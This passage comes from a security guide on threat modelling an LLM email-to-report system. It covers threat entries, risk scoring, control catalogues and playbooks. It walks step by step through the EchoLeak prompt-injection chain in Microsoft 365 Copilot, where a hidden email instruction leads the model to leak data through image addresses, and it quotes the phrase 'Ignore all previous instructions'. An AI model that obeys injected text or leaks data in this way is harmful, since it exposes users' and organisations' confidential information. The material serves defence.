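| Poisoning of the firm's own training data | The firm trains no model | It fine-tunes a model on past reports |
| Theft of the model from the firm | The supplier holds the model | It hosts an open model |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The system has no vector database, which finds text by similarity of meaning | It adds a search over past reports |

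Without the reasons, new staff can't tell which threats the team ruled out and which it never considered. The last column also makes the list useful to developers when they plan a change.

Sometimes an attack is possible but cannot cause the harm that worries the organisation. The Exchange gives the example of an agent that reads untrusted text but has no way to send data to an attacker. If leaks are the only concern, the organisation does not need to treat indirect prompt injection in that agent. The email-to-report firm can't use that argument, because its system is meant to send documents to outsiders.

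The team then adds the threats that the three methods missed:

- *Supply chain:* an attacker compromises the library that opens PDFs, or the supplier changes the model and reports get worse.
- *Improper output handling:* a report carries a harmful link or script into the customer's dashboard.
- *Excessive agency:* the report process can open every customer's records and send a report without approval.
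- *System prompt leakage:* a report reveals the developers' instructions to the model.
- *Misinformation:* the model gets a figure wrong and a customer makes a decision based on it.

Not all of these need their own entries. A hostile PDF can cause a leak because the report process has wide access, so the team can record that access as a precondition in the hostile PDF's entry.

The Exchange instead uses a decision tree of questions about the system to produce a similar list. If untrusted data enters a prompt, the team considers indirect prompt injection. If a supplier trains the model, the team considers whether someone tampered with it before delivery. If the model writes text, the team considers whether that text could carry an attack into other software. Other questions cover sensitive system prompts and actions the model can trigger. Every team must consider overuse of the model.

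For this firm, the decision tree leads to four of the five categories that all three methods missed. The exception is misinformation, because the Exchange's tree covers only attacks, not ordinary mistakes. ThreatFinderAI uses the Exchange as a source but still produced no supply chain threats for this system. That may be because its 2024 copy of the Exchange was older, but plain questions also have an advantage over diagram symbols, because they can ask about a supplier that the user hasn't drawn.

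### A complete entry

The team then writes an entry for each remaining threat. The example below covers a hostile instruction in a PDF. It uses the 2026 OWASP numbering given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) because some of the study's 2025 numbers have changed.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and title | MR-01: hostile instruction in a PDF puts another customer's data in a report |
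| Source | OWASP LLM01:2026 (prompt injection), LLM02:2026 (sensitive information disclosure) and LLM03:2026 (excessive agency); ATLAS AML.T0051.001 |
| Components | PDF process, customer records, record preparation, report process |
| Trust boundaries | Customer's email into the firm; report back to the customer |
| Threat actor | A customer, or someone using a customer's email account |
| Preconditions | Text from the PDF reaches the report process; its account can open all customers' records; nobody checks the report |
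| What happens | The model treats text in the PDF as an instruction, and the report process includes another customer's records in the sender's report |
| Data | Customers' names, contact details, sales figures and past reports |
| Consequence | The firm breaks a promise of confidentiality, may have to notify a regulator, and could lose both customers |
| Owner | Head of reporting |
| Evidence | ATLAS rates the technique "demonstrated"; nobody has tested this system |
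| Likelihood | 3 out of 5, plausible range 2 to 4 |
| Impact | 5 out of 5 |
| Score | 15, plausible range 10 to 20 |
| Playbook | PB-01, which begins by limiting the report account to the recipient's own records |
| Test and ticket | Test PI-04, in which a harmless PDF asks for a dummy customer's record; ticket 2281 |
| Residual risk | Not yet accepted; the managing director decides after the test |
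| Review | Every six months, and after any change to the model, prompt, account or connected data |

Including all these fields makes an entry slower to write, but most of them hold information that someone will ask for later. The preconditions show the owner where to intervene. The evidence field keeps readers from mistaking a guess for a fact when people copy the entry into other documents. The ticket number links the entry to the developers' existing work, as they requested.

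Each entry's owner should be someone who can change the system. If the head of reporting can't restrict the report account, she will have to persuade whoever can, and the entry may go unaddressed for months. The Exchange makes the organisation that builds and deploys a system responsible by default, and the organisation shares responsibility with the supplier for any part the supplier hosts. For MR-01, the firm controls the account, so it can't leave the restriction to Microsoft.

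One variation should have its own entry. A customer might innocently forward a PDF that somebody else wrote, such as a competitor's price list. The PDF's author won't receive the report, so stealing data this way is harder, but they could try to distort the report in their own favour. Limiting the account to the customer's own records would prevent the leak in MR-01 but not the distortion. If the team put both threats in one entry, it might close the ticket after fixing only the leak.

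### Scoring and ranking

The team scores each entry by multiplying its likelihood, from 1 (less than once in ten years) to 5 (every month), by its impact, from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (a threat to the business).

For MR-01 this gives 3 × 5 = 15. The impact score is fairly easy to defend, because the firm's customers may compete with one another. The likelihood score is harder to defend. The Exchange lists factors such as the attacker's access, skill and motive, the chance of getting caught, the number of possible attackers, the system's susceptibility and any record of past attempts. Any customer can send a PDF and might want a rival's figures, which raises the likelihood, but a customer has a contract with the firm and would be easy to trace, which lowers it. The firm has no record of an attempt and no test results.

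The table shows the ranking and what happens if the team lowers the likelihood of MR-01 by one step.

| Entry | Likelihood × impact | Score | Score with MR-01's likelihood at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR-01: hostile PDF exposes another customer's data | 3 × 5 | 15 (first) | 10 (joint second) |
| MR-02: wrong figure misleads a customer | 4 × 3 | 12 (second) | 12 (first) |
| MR-03: compromised PDF library exposes customer files | 2 × 5 | 10 (third) | 10 (joint second) |
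| MR-04: harmful link or script reaches the dashboard | 2 × 4 | 8 (fourth) | 8 (fourth) |
| MR-05: oversized PDFs run up the bill | 3 × 2 | 6 (fifth) | 6 (fifth) |
| MR-06: report reveals the model's instructions | 2 × 1 | 2 (sixth) | 2 (sixth) |

The most urgent threat is now a wrong figure, even though the system hasn't changed. Raising the impact of MR-02 from 3 to 4 would have a similar effect, because its score would rise to 16, above MR-01's 15.

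Changing a threat's likelihood by one step changes its score by the value of its impact, which is 5 points for MR-01 but only 2 for MR-05. The scores of the most damaging threats therefore depend most on the likelihood guess, and for a new system that guess usually has the least evidence behind it. Shostack's complaint that guidance asks teams to estimate what they can't know applies here.

The firm can still use the scores if it treats them as rough estimates. MR-01's range of 10 to 20 includes MR-02's score of 12, so the team doesn't need to debate which comes first. It can start with the account restriction, which is cheap and would greatly reduce the harm from MR-01. If it ranks by impact first, as Microsoft recommends for very large systems, MR-01 and MR-03 tie for first regardless of likelihood. The team can also replace some of the guesswork by testing how often an instruction in a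 PDF works, though a test can't show how many customers will try one.

Another option is to estimate losses in money. In ThreatFinderAI, an expert gives a low and a high figure for the number of incidents and for the loss from each, with a level of confidence in each range. The tool fits a probability distribution to each range, draws from both 100,000 times and reports a spread of total losses. Von der Assen and colleagues tried this method with a legal advisory company that was considering a model to draft objection letters. Before scoring anything, they narrowed the tool's suggestions to three threats by concentrating on customer data and excluding threats that arise only during model development.

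The expert expected the company to lose customers over a data leak between zero and five times in ten years, at a cost of 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. The tool's pessimistic estimate, which about a fifth of the simulated totals should exceed, was 2.67 million francs. That is more than the expert's highest number of incidents multiplied by the highest cost (5 × 500,000 = 2.5 million). The pessimistic estimates for the other two scenarios also exceed the product of their upper limits. The expert allowed some chance of exceeding each limit, but that seems unlikely to account for a fifth of the totals. Users of such a tool should make this comparison before showing the results to a board.

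A range of losses is more informative than a score of 15 because a director can compare it with the price of insurance. Producing it still involves guesswork, since the expert has to supply the ranges.

### Shostack's shorter list

All this is a lot of work for a small firm, and Shostack thinks many teams give up on it. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, he argues that security teams already have too much information and become paralysed when they try to account for every theoretical attack. *Threat Modeling LLMs* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2026) lists the problems he sees in practice: catalogues take a long time to learn, and engineers who work through them end up with threats that STRIDE already covers or findings that nobody can act on.

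Shostack's (2026) reply is PHANTOM-B, a list of eight threats short enough for a wallet card. It is designed for organisations that call a model, including one on their own machines, and omits threats that matter only to those who train one. It also omits controls, because they change faster than the threats. The team uses the eight names as prompts for discussion and needn't sort every finding into one of them. The questions in this table adapt them to the email-to-report system.

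| PHANTOM-B threat | Question for the firm |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | What could a customer's PDF make the report process do? |
| Hallucination | What happens if a report contains a figure that appears in none of the sources? |
| Anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person) | Does any safeguard consist of telling the model not to do something? |
| Non-explainability | Could staff show a customer where a figure came from? |
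| Training issues | How would the firm notice that bad training data had affected the supplier's model? |
| Over-reliance | Who reads a report before the customer does? |
| Missing security engineering | Has the team applied STRIDE and its usual checks to everything around the model? |
| Biases | Are reports less accurate for some countries or industries? |

The list's entries for hallucination and over-reliance point a team to MR-02, the wrong figure that all three methods and the Exchange's decision tree missed. The list helps less with the compromised PDF library and the harmful link on the dashboard. Both fall under "missing security engineering", which Shostack calls a catch-all, so a team will find them only if it does the ordinary security work.

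Shostack says that he developed PHANTOM-B with large cloud companies and banks, and that a team can apply it to any system in under an hour. He has published no measurements to support that time, and he sells training in threat modelling. His comparison table, which rates PHANTOM-B as easier to use than ATLAS or the OWASP list, reflects his own judgement. The study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues is small, but it does show which threats each of its methods missed.

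His objection is more convincing against reading a long catalogue than against owning one. The legal advisory company had access to a large catalogue but discussed only three threats, because the tool removed most of the others beforehand. The email-to-report firm has no such tool in its daily work. It could use the eight prompts in a first meeting and write entries for the threats it finds. In a second session, someone could check those entries against the OWASP list, starting with the supply chain and the handling of model output.

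## Pairing each threat with controls: published libraries for banks and for government

The email-to-report firm's entry for a hostile PDF, MR-01, points to a playbook whose only step so far is to limit what the report account can open. The firm needs controls to write the rest, but the catalogues it has used supply few. Some published libraries link risks to controls, including one by members of a financial industry foundation and one by a Singapore government agency.

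### The FINOS catalogue

The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) publishes the *AI Governance Framework*, a catalogue of risks and mitigations for financial firms that use generative AI. Version 3 (FINOS, 2026), dated 26 October, contains 24 risks (11 operational, 10 security and 3 regulatory) and 25 mitigations (17 preventative and 8 detective). *AI Governance Framework v1 Released* (Eberhardt, 2025) announced the first version, which had 34 items in all. FINOS later added six pairs of risks and mitigations for agents.

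Prompt injection is risk RI-10. The description covers the direct and indirect forms and lists possible effects of each on a bank, such as exposed customer data or a biased loan decision. In one example, which is very close to MR-01, a user uploads a document with hidden instructions for the model to expose customer data.

Several mitigations bear on RI-10, and they do different jobs.

| FINOS mitigation | What it does | What the email-to-report firm could take from it |
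|---|---|---|
| MI-03, filtering | Blocks suspicious input and checks output for leaks | Scan the text of each PDF and each finished report |
| MI-04, observability | Records inputs, queries and outputs so that staff can spot attempts | Log every customer record that the report process requests |
| MI-16, preserving access controls | Keeps the original permissions on data that a model uses | Let the report process open only the recipient's records |
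| MI-17, AI firewall | Inspects traffic between users, models, agents and tools | Put one checkpoint in front of the model and one behind it |

FINOS warns that lists of forbidden words and patterns catch email addresses and known attack strings but tend to miss subtle prompt injections. It describes a more advanced option, a second model that judges the main model's inputs and outputs. But the second model also processes the hostile text, so an attacker can try to give it instructions too.

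Filtering also conflicts with streaming, in which a chatbot displays its answer word by word, because the software can't check the whole answer before the user sees part of it. The email-to-report firm doesn't have this problem because it can check each finished report in full before sending it.

FINOS doesn't expect a bank to adopt the whole library. In its *A heuristic approach to identifying GenAI risks*, the team first states what the application will do, whom it will affect and where it will run, then works through guided questions to identify what could go wrong and which controls to apply. A team should read the full descriptions before it drops anything. The title of RI-02 mentions only vector stores, which the email-to-report firm doesn't have, but the description also covers prompt logs and caches. The firm will have a prompt log once it follows MI-04.

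A bank adapting the catalogue also has to find out which rules apply to it. FINOS's *Regulatory References* lists 13 outside laws, standards and catalogues that FINOS maps its items to. One is SR 11-7, the US guidance on managing model risk. According to FINOS, US regulators revised that guidance in April 2026 to exclude generative and agentic AI, while the equivalent British guidance still covers both. A bank that uses the same chatbot in London and New York may therefore have to validate it as a model only in London, though it would still have other duties in New York, such as those under fair-lending law.

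### Starting from what an agent can do

The FINOS catalogue starts with a list of risks, and the team decides which ones fit. The Agentic Risk & Capability framework, which Khoo, Foo and Lee introduce in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, starts with the agent's abilities. It is meant to help organisations govern systems that can run code, use the internet and change files on their own. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. According to GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, the agency's Responsible AI team develops the framework with feedback from the digital ministry and the national cybersecurity agency.

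Outside GovTech, a separate national framework also refers to this one for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*. Adopters should treat these controls as samples, because the right control depends on what a particular agent can access.

The email-to-report firm can try this approach on a planned change. Suppose its developers want the report process to search the web for current prices. The new capability, internet access, creates two risks. A web page could contain hidden instructions to the model, and a search query could send a customer's sales figures outside the firm.

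The firm can reduce the first risk by letting the process reach only a short list of price sites. It can reduce the second by having ordinary software build each query from a fixed list of products and countries, so that the model never writes free text into the query. A log of every request would help with both. The firm would add two entries to its threat library and a playbook for them before the developers switch the search on.

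With the FINOS catalogue alone, somebody would have to notice that a price search affects both RI-10 and RI-25, which covers attacks that make an agent misuse its tools. A team that lists capabilities is less likely to miss this, because its analysis starts with the new tool. But a capability list gives little help with MR-02, the wrong figure in a report, because a model needs no special capability to get a number wrong. FINOS covers that threat as RI-04, hallucination. The firm could reasonably build its library from the catalogue, then go through the capabilities whenever a developer adds a tool or widens an account's access.

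### Starting from the defence

AIDEFEND, the open catalogue of defences, works in the opposite direction, letting a user look up a defence to see which threats it counters. Its creator, Edward Lee, says in Help Net Security's *AIDEFEND* that he mapped each technique to threats in ATLAS, MAESTRO and the OWASP lists. AITBM's *AIDEFEND Mapping*, a page by the makers of a risk-scoring tool, reports 86 techniques under seven tactics and nine source frameworks.

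This arrangement suits a firm that already owns some security tools. If the email-to-report firm pays for a log management service, it can look up logging in AIDEFEND, find the related threats and compare them with its own entries. It can also search for ATLAS technique AML.T0051.001 to get a list of candidate controls for MR-01. The firm can adapt the wording freely because Lee released *AIDEFEND* under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit but has no share-alike condition.

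For each of its AI security controls, Google also lists the risks it addresses and who can implement it. The control for secure machine-learning tools covers four risks, including data poisoning and model theft. It applies to companies that create models, and to companies that use models, but only if they store them. The email-to-report firm stores no model, so it can skip this control without studying the four risks.

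AITBM says its users can see exactly how much a defence lowers their risk score. That figure comes from a formula, so the firm still has to test for itself whether its report process follows an instruction in a PDF once the defence is in place.

A firm that works only from a catalogue of defences will also miss any threat the catalogue doesn't cover. To find those threats, it has to compare its controls with its whole threat library.

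### A matrix of threats and controls

Threats and controls have a many-to-many relationship. FINOS's *AI Firewall Implementation and Management*, for example, lists seven kinds of threat for a single firewall, from prompt injection to harmful content. Each threat also needs several controls, because different types of control do different jobs. A preventive control makes the harm less likely, a detective control reveals that it is happening, and a corrective control limits the damage and restores normal service. The FINOS catalogue has no corrective class, although some of its mitigations mention incident response.

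Lists can hide these differences. FINOS's *Table 2*, a crosswalk, lists eight risks beside a group of mitigations that includes access control, encryption of stored data and the AI firewall. Encrypting stored data does nothing against prompt injection, one of the eight risks, because the model reads the text after decryption. FINOS also marks the mitigation for preserving access controls as detective in its identifier, though in the email-to-report system it would mainly prevent access. The firm should classify each control by what it does in the firm's own system.

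This matrix shows the links between four of the firm's entries and five controls it might have. P stands for preventive, D for detective and C for corrective.

| Threat | AI firewall | Report account limited to the recipient's records | Alerts on record requests | Power to stop and withdraw reports | Spending alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-01: hostile PDF exposes another customer's data | P | P | D | C | – |
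| MR-03: compromised PDF library exposes customer files | – | – | – | – | – |
| MR-04: harmful link or script reaches the dashboard | P | – | – | C | – |
| MR-05: oversized PDFs run up the bill | P | – | – | – | D |

The row for MR-03 is empty. The PDF library runs before any text reaches the model, so a compromised version could send customers' files to an attacker over an ordinary network connection that bypasses the AI firewall. The account limit and the alerts cover only the report process, and withdrawing reports wouldn't bring the files back. All five controls were chosen with the model and its output in mind, but this threat is in ordinary software.

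The firm can fill the row with ordinary security measures. It can pin the library to one version and check each update before installing it. It can also run the PDF process in an isolated environment without internet access, so that even a compromised library cannot send the files out. For detection, an alert would flag any attempt to connect to the outside. For correction, the firm can go back to the previous version and replace any passwords or keys the library could have read.

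The column for the AI firewall has the opposite problem. It has marks in three rows, and the firewall is the only preventive control in two of them, MR-04 and MR-05. If the firewall fails, harmful links go through until someone withdraws the report, and oversized PDFs run up costs until the spending alert goes off. The firm also has to decide whether to let traffic through unchecked during an outage, which exposes it to all three threats, or stop all reports.

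FINOS gives reasons to expect some failures even with the firewall running: attacks change, harmless requests can look suspicious, and a strict filter blocks legitimate work. In its example, a bank chatbot's firewall stops a user who types "Ignore all previous instructions" and asks for the chief executive's contact details. That is about the easiest injection to recognise. A sentence in a PDF that reads like a normal request for comparison figures would be much harder to spot.

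In another part of the example, the firewall blocks a customer's request to buy shares because the bank doesn't allow the chatbot to trade. A simpler control would be not to connect the chatbot to the trading system, so that the request would fail whether or not the firewall recognised it. The email-to-report firm can also use controls that don't rely on the firewall or a model's judgement. The dashboard can display reports as plain text, without active links or scripts, and the mail server can reject PDFs above a certain size.

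The number of marks in a row can overstate how well the firm is protected. Suppose the firm had two filters that each missed 10% of hostile PDFs. If their misses were unrelated, only 1% of the PDFs would get past both (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If both filters used the same judge model, they might miss the same PDFs, and the figure could be close to 10%. Two marks therefore count as two defences only if the controls fail for different reasons. The filter and the account limit do, because a database permission applies whatever text the PDF contains.

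The team may also mark a cell as covered just because a product brochure claims it is. The firm can avoid this by replacing each letter with the number and date of the latest test, so that cells with no test are visibly unproven. The OWASP AI Exchange publishes a longer list of threats in its threat matrix and its "periodic table" of threats and controls, which the team can check for rows it has forgotten.

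### The fields of a playbook

The MR-01 entry describes the threat, while its playbook needs to describe the work in enough detail for someone who wasn't at the meeting to carry it out. The version of PB-01 below uses the same invented settings.

| Field | Question it answers | PB-01 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts the work? | A new source of text for the report process; a change to its model, prompt, account or data; an alert |
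| Owner | Who must see that it is done? | Head of reporting; the database administrator makes the permission change |
| Steps | What do people do, and in what order? | Bind each report job to one customer; make the database refuse requests for anyone else's records; log refusals; tell the duty analyst how to respond |
| Test | How does the firm know that the control works? | Permission test on every build; test PI-04 before release and after each change |
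| Detection | What would show an attack in progress? | The report process requests a record that doesn't belong to the recipient |
| Response | What happens then? | Stop reports to that sender; keep the PDF, the prompt and the log; check earlier reports; withdraw affected ones; call the owner and the privacy lead |
| Residual risk | What remains, and who accepts it? | A PDF can still distort the sender's own report, and a record filed under the wrong customer can still leak; the managing director decides |
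| Review date | When does someone look again? | 1 April 2027, or sooner if a trigger occurs |

The steps should specify that the software that received the email sets the customer's identity before the model reads anything. The database then adds that identity as a condition to every request, a feature known as row-level security, and refuses requests for any other customer's record. Letting the model supply the customer number and then checking it isn't enough, because a hostile PDF could contain instructions to give a different one.

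PB-01 names one owner and one person who makes the change. NIST warns that risk management works less well when information about responsibilities and chains of command is unclear. If the owner were "the security team", the head of reporting and the database administrator could each assume the other had dealt with the change.

In the permission test, a short program starts a job for one dummy customer and requests the record of another. No model is involved, so the database should refuse every time, and if even one request succeeds, the control has failed. FINOS's *Governance as Code* describes a gate that checks controls every time developers build a new version of the software. The permission test would fit there, and a failed test would block the release.

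PI-04, the test with the harmless PDF, involves the model, so its result can vary. FINOS accepts in its mitigation on acceptance testing (MI-05) that an application built on a language model may pass with less than a 100% success rate. That is sensible for a report's style, but the firm should require no failures when testing for leaks of another customer's data. It can do so because the database decides whether to release the data.

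A clean result in PI-04 doesn't by itself show that the database restriction works, because the model might have ignored the PDF anyway. The tester should therefore also run the test in a separate environment with dummy data and the restriction turned off. If the leak occurs there and stops when the tester turns the restriction on, the control has worked. If no leak occurs with the restriction off, the tester needs a PDF that causes one.

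The response also has to allow for causes other than an attack on the AI. OWASP's (2025) incident response guide for generative AI includes a section on telling AI incidents from ordinary cyber incidents, with diagnostic criteria for each layer of a system. If one customer's sales figures turn up in another's report, the cause might be a hostile PDF, a bug in the process that prepares the records, or a stolen staff password. Blocking the sender helps only if the PDF is the cause. Under PB-01, the analyst therefore keeps the PDF, the prompt and the log before anyone cleans up.

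The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* recommends reviewing policies and procedures at least once a year or after significant changes. Although written for companies that supply models, this is a reasonable minimum for customers too. PB-01 sets its review date at six months because the supplier can change the model between annual reviews. FINOS warns in RI-05 that suppliers sometimes do this without telling customers, so a review that waits for an announced change may come too late.

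### Writing a step that someone can check

Many playbooks contain a step such as "monitor outputs regularly" without specifying who should check which outputs, how often, what counts as a problem or what to do about one. Nobody could show that a colleague had failed to carry out a step this vague. FINOS complains in its *Governance as Code* material that human oversight often exists in policy documents but not in the running system, and vague steps make that likely.

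It may also be impossible to carry out. If the firm sends 120 reports a day and each takes five minutes to read carefully, reading them all would take ten hours. An analyst who did so would probably still miss a leak, because a sales figure in a table doesn't show whose it is.

It is better to monitor the record requests. Once the database restriction is in place, the report process has no legitimate reason to request another customer's record, so refusals should be rare and each one is worth investigating. The log needs only the time, the process, the job and the number of the requested record. It can omit the prompt text, since storing that would create another set of customer data to protect. FINOS similarly recommends in MI-04 that firms record prompts and tool arguments only if they deliberately choose to.

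The step could then read:

> When the database refuses a request from the report process, the system pauses that report and alerts the duty analyst within five minutes. Within one working hour, the analyst opens the PDF and the log and records the cause as "attack", "software fault" or "unknown". If the cause is "attack" or "unknown", the analyst starts the PB-01 response and phones the head of reporting. On the first Monday of each month, the security lead triggers a refusal using a dummy customer, without warning the analyst.

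An auditor can check every part of this from the records, which show when the alert was raised, who made the analyst's decision and when, and the result of the monthly exercise. If the alert takes twenty minutes, or nobody opens it before lunch, the step has failed and the head of reporting has a specific fault to fix. The owner field lists her name, so the security lead knows whom to tell.

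## Input sanitisation: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

PB-01, the playbook for a hostile PDF, relies so far on a database that blocks requests for other customers' records. It has no steps for the PDF itself. Input sanitisation means checking, cleaning and labelling outside content before a model reads it, though security teams often use the term for similar work on the model's output too. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security used an email to get past several of these measures in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and named the flaw EchoLeak.

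### What Microsoft and the CVE record disclosed

A CVE record is a numbered entry in a public list of software flaws. The record for EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711, appeared on 11 June 2025. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the record's one-sentence description, which states that command injection through AI let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. A useful library entry needs more detail than this description provides.

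Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Microsoft's analysts judged that an attacker could reach other components through the flawed one and alter some data, while NIST's judged that an attacker could do neither. Under the standard scoring formula, reaching other components is enough to raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6. A team that copies a severity score into its threat library therefore also adopts the scorer's view of where the trust boundaries are.

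Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed the flaw before it affected customers and that they did not need to act (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* notes that Microsoft's advisory reported no attacks in the wild. Aim had reported the flaw in January. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was a very long time to fix such a flaw, and that the delay was partly because Microsoft first had to find the right teams and explain this kind of attack to them.

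Customers could do little during those months. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that Aim, which discovered the flaw, knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Customers could still have limited the loss by using the labels and policies that Microsoft (2025) describes, which keep chosen files out of Copilot's summaries. A customer's playbook for a supplier-hosted assistant should therefore record which data the assistant can reach and who can switch it off.

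### How an email could cause a leak

Aim called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack. The employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link, but did have to ask Copilot something. Copilot answers by searching the user's mailbox, files and chats for relevant material, and the attack began when that search returned the attacker's email. The controls in the last column could have stopped the attack at each step.

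| Component | Trust boundary | What happened | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Outside sender to the organisation | Microsoft's injection detector let the email through | Keep outside email away from Copilot unless the user asks for it |
| Retrieval | Outside text into a prompt with internal files | Copilot put the email beside internal material | Answer from internal sources or from outside email, never both |
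| Model | Outside text to internal data | The model copied sensitive details into a web address in its reply | Withhold internal data from a model that has read outside text |
| Output filter | Model's reply to the chat window | The filter removed the usual form of link but missed a rarer one | Rebuild the reply from a short list of permitted elements |
| Browser | Organisation to the internet | The browser tried to load an image from that address | Show no outside images in replies |
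| Microsoft Teams service | Permitted domain to the attacker's server | The service fetched the attacker's address for the browser | Permit no address that will fetch any other address |

Text from an outsider caused the model to use data that the outsider had no right to see, which Ravia calls an "LLM scope violation". The links after that only carried the data out.

Copilot's reply didn't cite the email, because Aim had included an instruction to leave it out. Ordinary software can prevent this omission by listing the retrieved documents beside each reply, so the list doesn't depend on the model.

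Reddy and Gujral (2025) include a table in *EchoLeak* that uses ticks and crosses to show which defences should break each link in the attack chain. The ticks are predictions, because they ran no experiments, although one sentence mentions "our tests". Some ticks look optimistic. For example, Reddy and Gujral expect a strict list of permitted addresses to close the Teams route, but Copilot already had a list and the browser enforced it. The attack still worked because one permitted address would fetch any other address it was given.

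Microsoft later patched another such chain, SearchLeak, in the same product. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the victim had to click once, on a genuine microsoft.com link. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reports that the chain included image fetches through Bing. Ravia had published a list of permitted image sources a year earlier, and Bing was on it. A team that finds one permitted address can be used this way should test all the others.

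The pattern is also older than EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email caused Copilot to hide inbox data in a link, though the user then had to click it. Willison (2025) had seen such leaks in a dozen products. He attributes them to a combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, all of which are present in the email-to-report system.

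### What each layer stops and misses

When a PDF arrives at the firm, file limits apply first. The mail server can reject encrypted files, very large files, and files that aren't really PDFs, whatever their names. The PDF process can stop after a fixed time or a fixed amount of unpacked data, since a small file can expand enormously. These limits help prevent runaway bills and some attacks on the PDF library, but they don't block hostile instructions in the document's text. Microsoft points out that even a plain text file can carry an injection.

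The extracted text may contain invisible characters from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. An attacker can use them to hide instructions from human readers. Software can delete most of them, but it has to keep the few that Persian, several Indian scripts and some emoji need. Normalisation converts variants of a character, such as full-width letters, to a standard form so that a detector recognises the words. It doesn't merge letters from different alphabets, so lookalikes such as the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" remain different characters.

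Strong normalisation can also damage a business document by turning a superscript 1 into an ordinary 1. A sales figure of 4,500 with a footnote mark then becomes 4,5001, which software may read as 45,001, so the firm should use the strongly normalised copy only for detection. None of these steps removes white text on a white page, because it consists of ordinary letters. To find it, the firm could turn each page into an image, run text recognition on the image, and compare the result with the extracted text.

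Active content is anything in a file that runs or loads by itself, such as a script or an external image. The PDF process should discard it and pass on only text. This protects the people and programs that open the file, but a prompt injection written as ordinary text still gets through.

The next measure is to mark the text as coming from outside. Microsoft calls its method Spotlighting. Developers can put a random marker before and after the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode all of it in a form the model can decode. They also instruct the model not to obey anything in the marked text. The marker has to be random because an attacker who knew it could fake the end of the marked text. Microsoft classes Spotlighting as a probabilistic defence, meaning it makes attacks less likely to work but may not stop them all.

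The firm also has to save the mark with the text in the customer's records. Otherwise, the report process will later treat a stranger's words as the firm's own data.

An injection detector is a model that classifies text as hostile or harmless. Microsoft's detector missed Aim's email because the instructions read like ordinary requests to an employee. Ravia adds that developers lack good examples of real attacks for training such detectors. A list of forbidden phrases is even weaker than a detector. A detector is useful mainly for stopping crude attacks and alerting the firm that someone is attempting them.

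Software should treat the model's output as untrusted too. It can encode the output by converting characters with a special meaning in web pages to harmless equivalents, so that the dashboard displays a script as text instead of running it. The firm can also remove links and images. Amazon fixed a leak in its Amazon Q assistant by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI*. None of these measures would catch another customer's sales figures in a plain table.

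Browser restrictions don't cover requests that come from a server. Researchers showed this with ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the provider's own service sent out the inbox data, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might have recorded nothing. The firm's report process also runs on a server, so that server needs its own short list of permitted destinations.

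Withholding tools and data from a model that has read outside text can prevent a leak even when every other defence has failed. This follows OWASP's advice, quoted by Help Net Security, to build a system in which "nothing important breaks" when the model is fooled. The restriction also makes the assistant less useful. For example, if it never sees outside email and internal files together, it can't check a supplier's new offer against the old contract.

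### Why nobody can clean a sentence the way they clean a database query

Sanitising works well in web security because database languages have a fixed grammar. In SQL, a quotation mark ends a piece of text, so software can neutralise it, and a parameterised query avoids the problem altogether. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a general category, the failure to neutralise special elements, but English has no such elements.

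Suppose a PDF contains the request "include last year's figures for Northgate Tools". This is ordinary business if Northgate sent the PDF, but an attempt to obtain confidential data if a competitor did. The words are the same, so a filter that looks only at the text cannot distinguish the two cases. The firm has to know who sent the PDF and what that customer may see, and it can look up both in its own database.

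David C suggests thinking of a language model as a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so developers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

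He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases and few had defences. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

### CaMeL and the design patterns for agents

The software around a model may be able to separate instructions from data even if the model can't. David C points to CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major attempts to do this. Debenedetti and colleagues describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

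Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address in some meeting notes. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to open the notes, find the address and send the report. Another model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every action against the developers' rules before carrying it out. Hidden text in the notes can't add a step, because the program was written before the notes were read. It can still supply a false address, so the developers need a rule about which recipients are allowed.

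Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. With its security guarantees in force, it completed 77% of the tasks, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% an undefended system completed. The reduction seems modest for a guarantee, though it doesn't account for the work of writing the rules. The design also works poorly for requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because nobody can write the program before reading the email.

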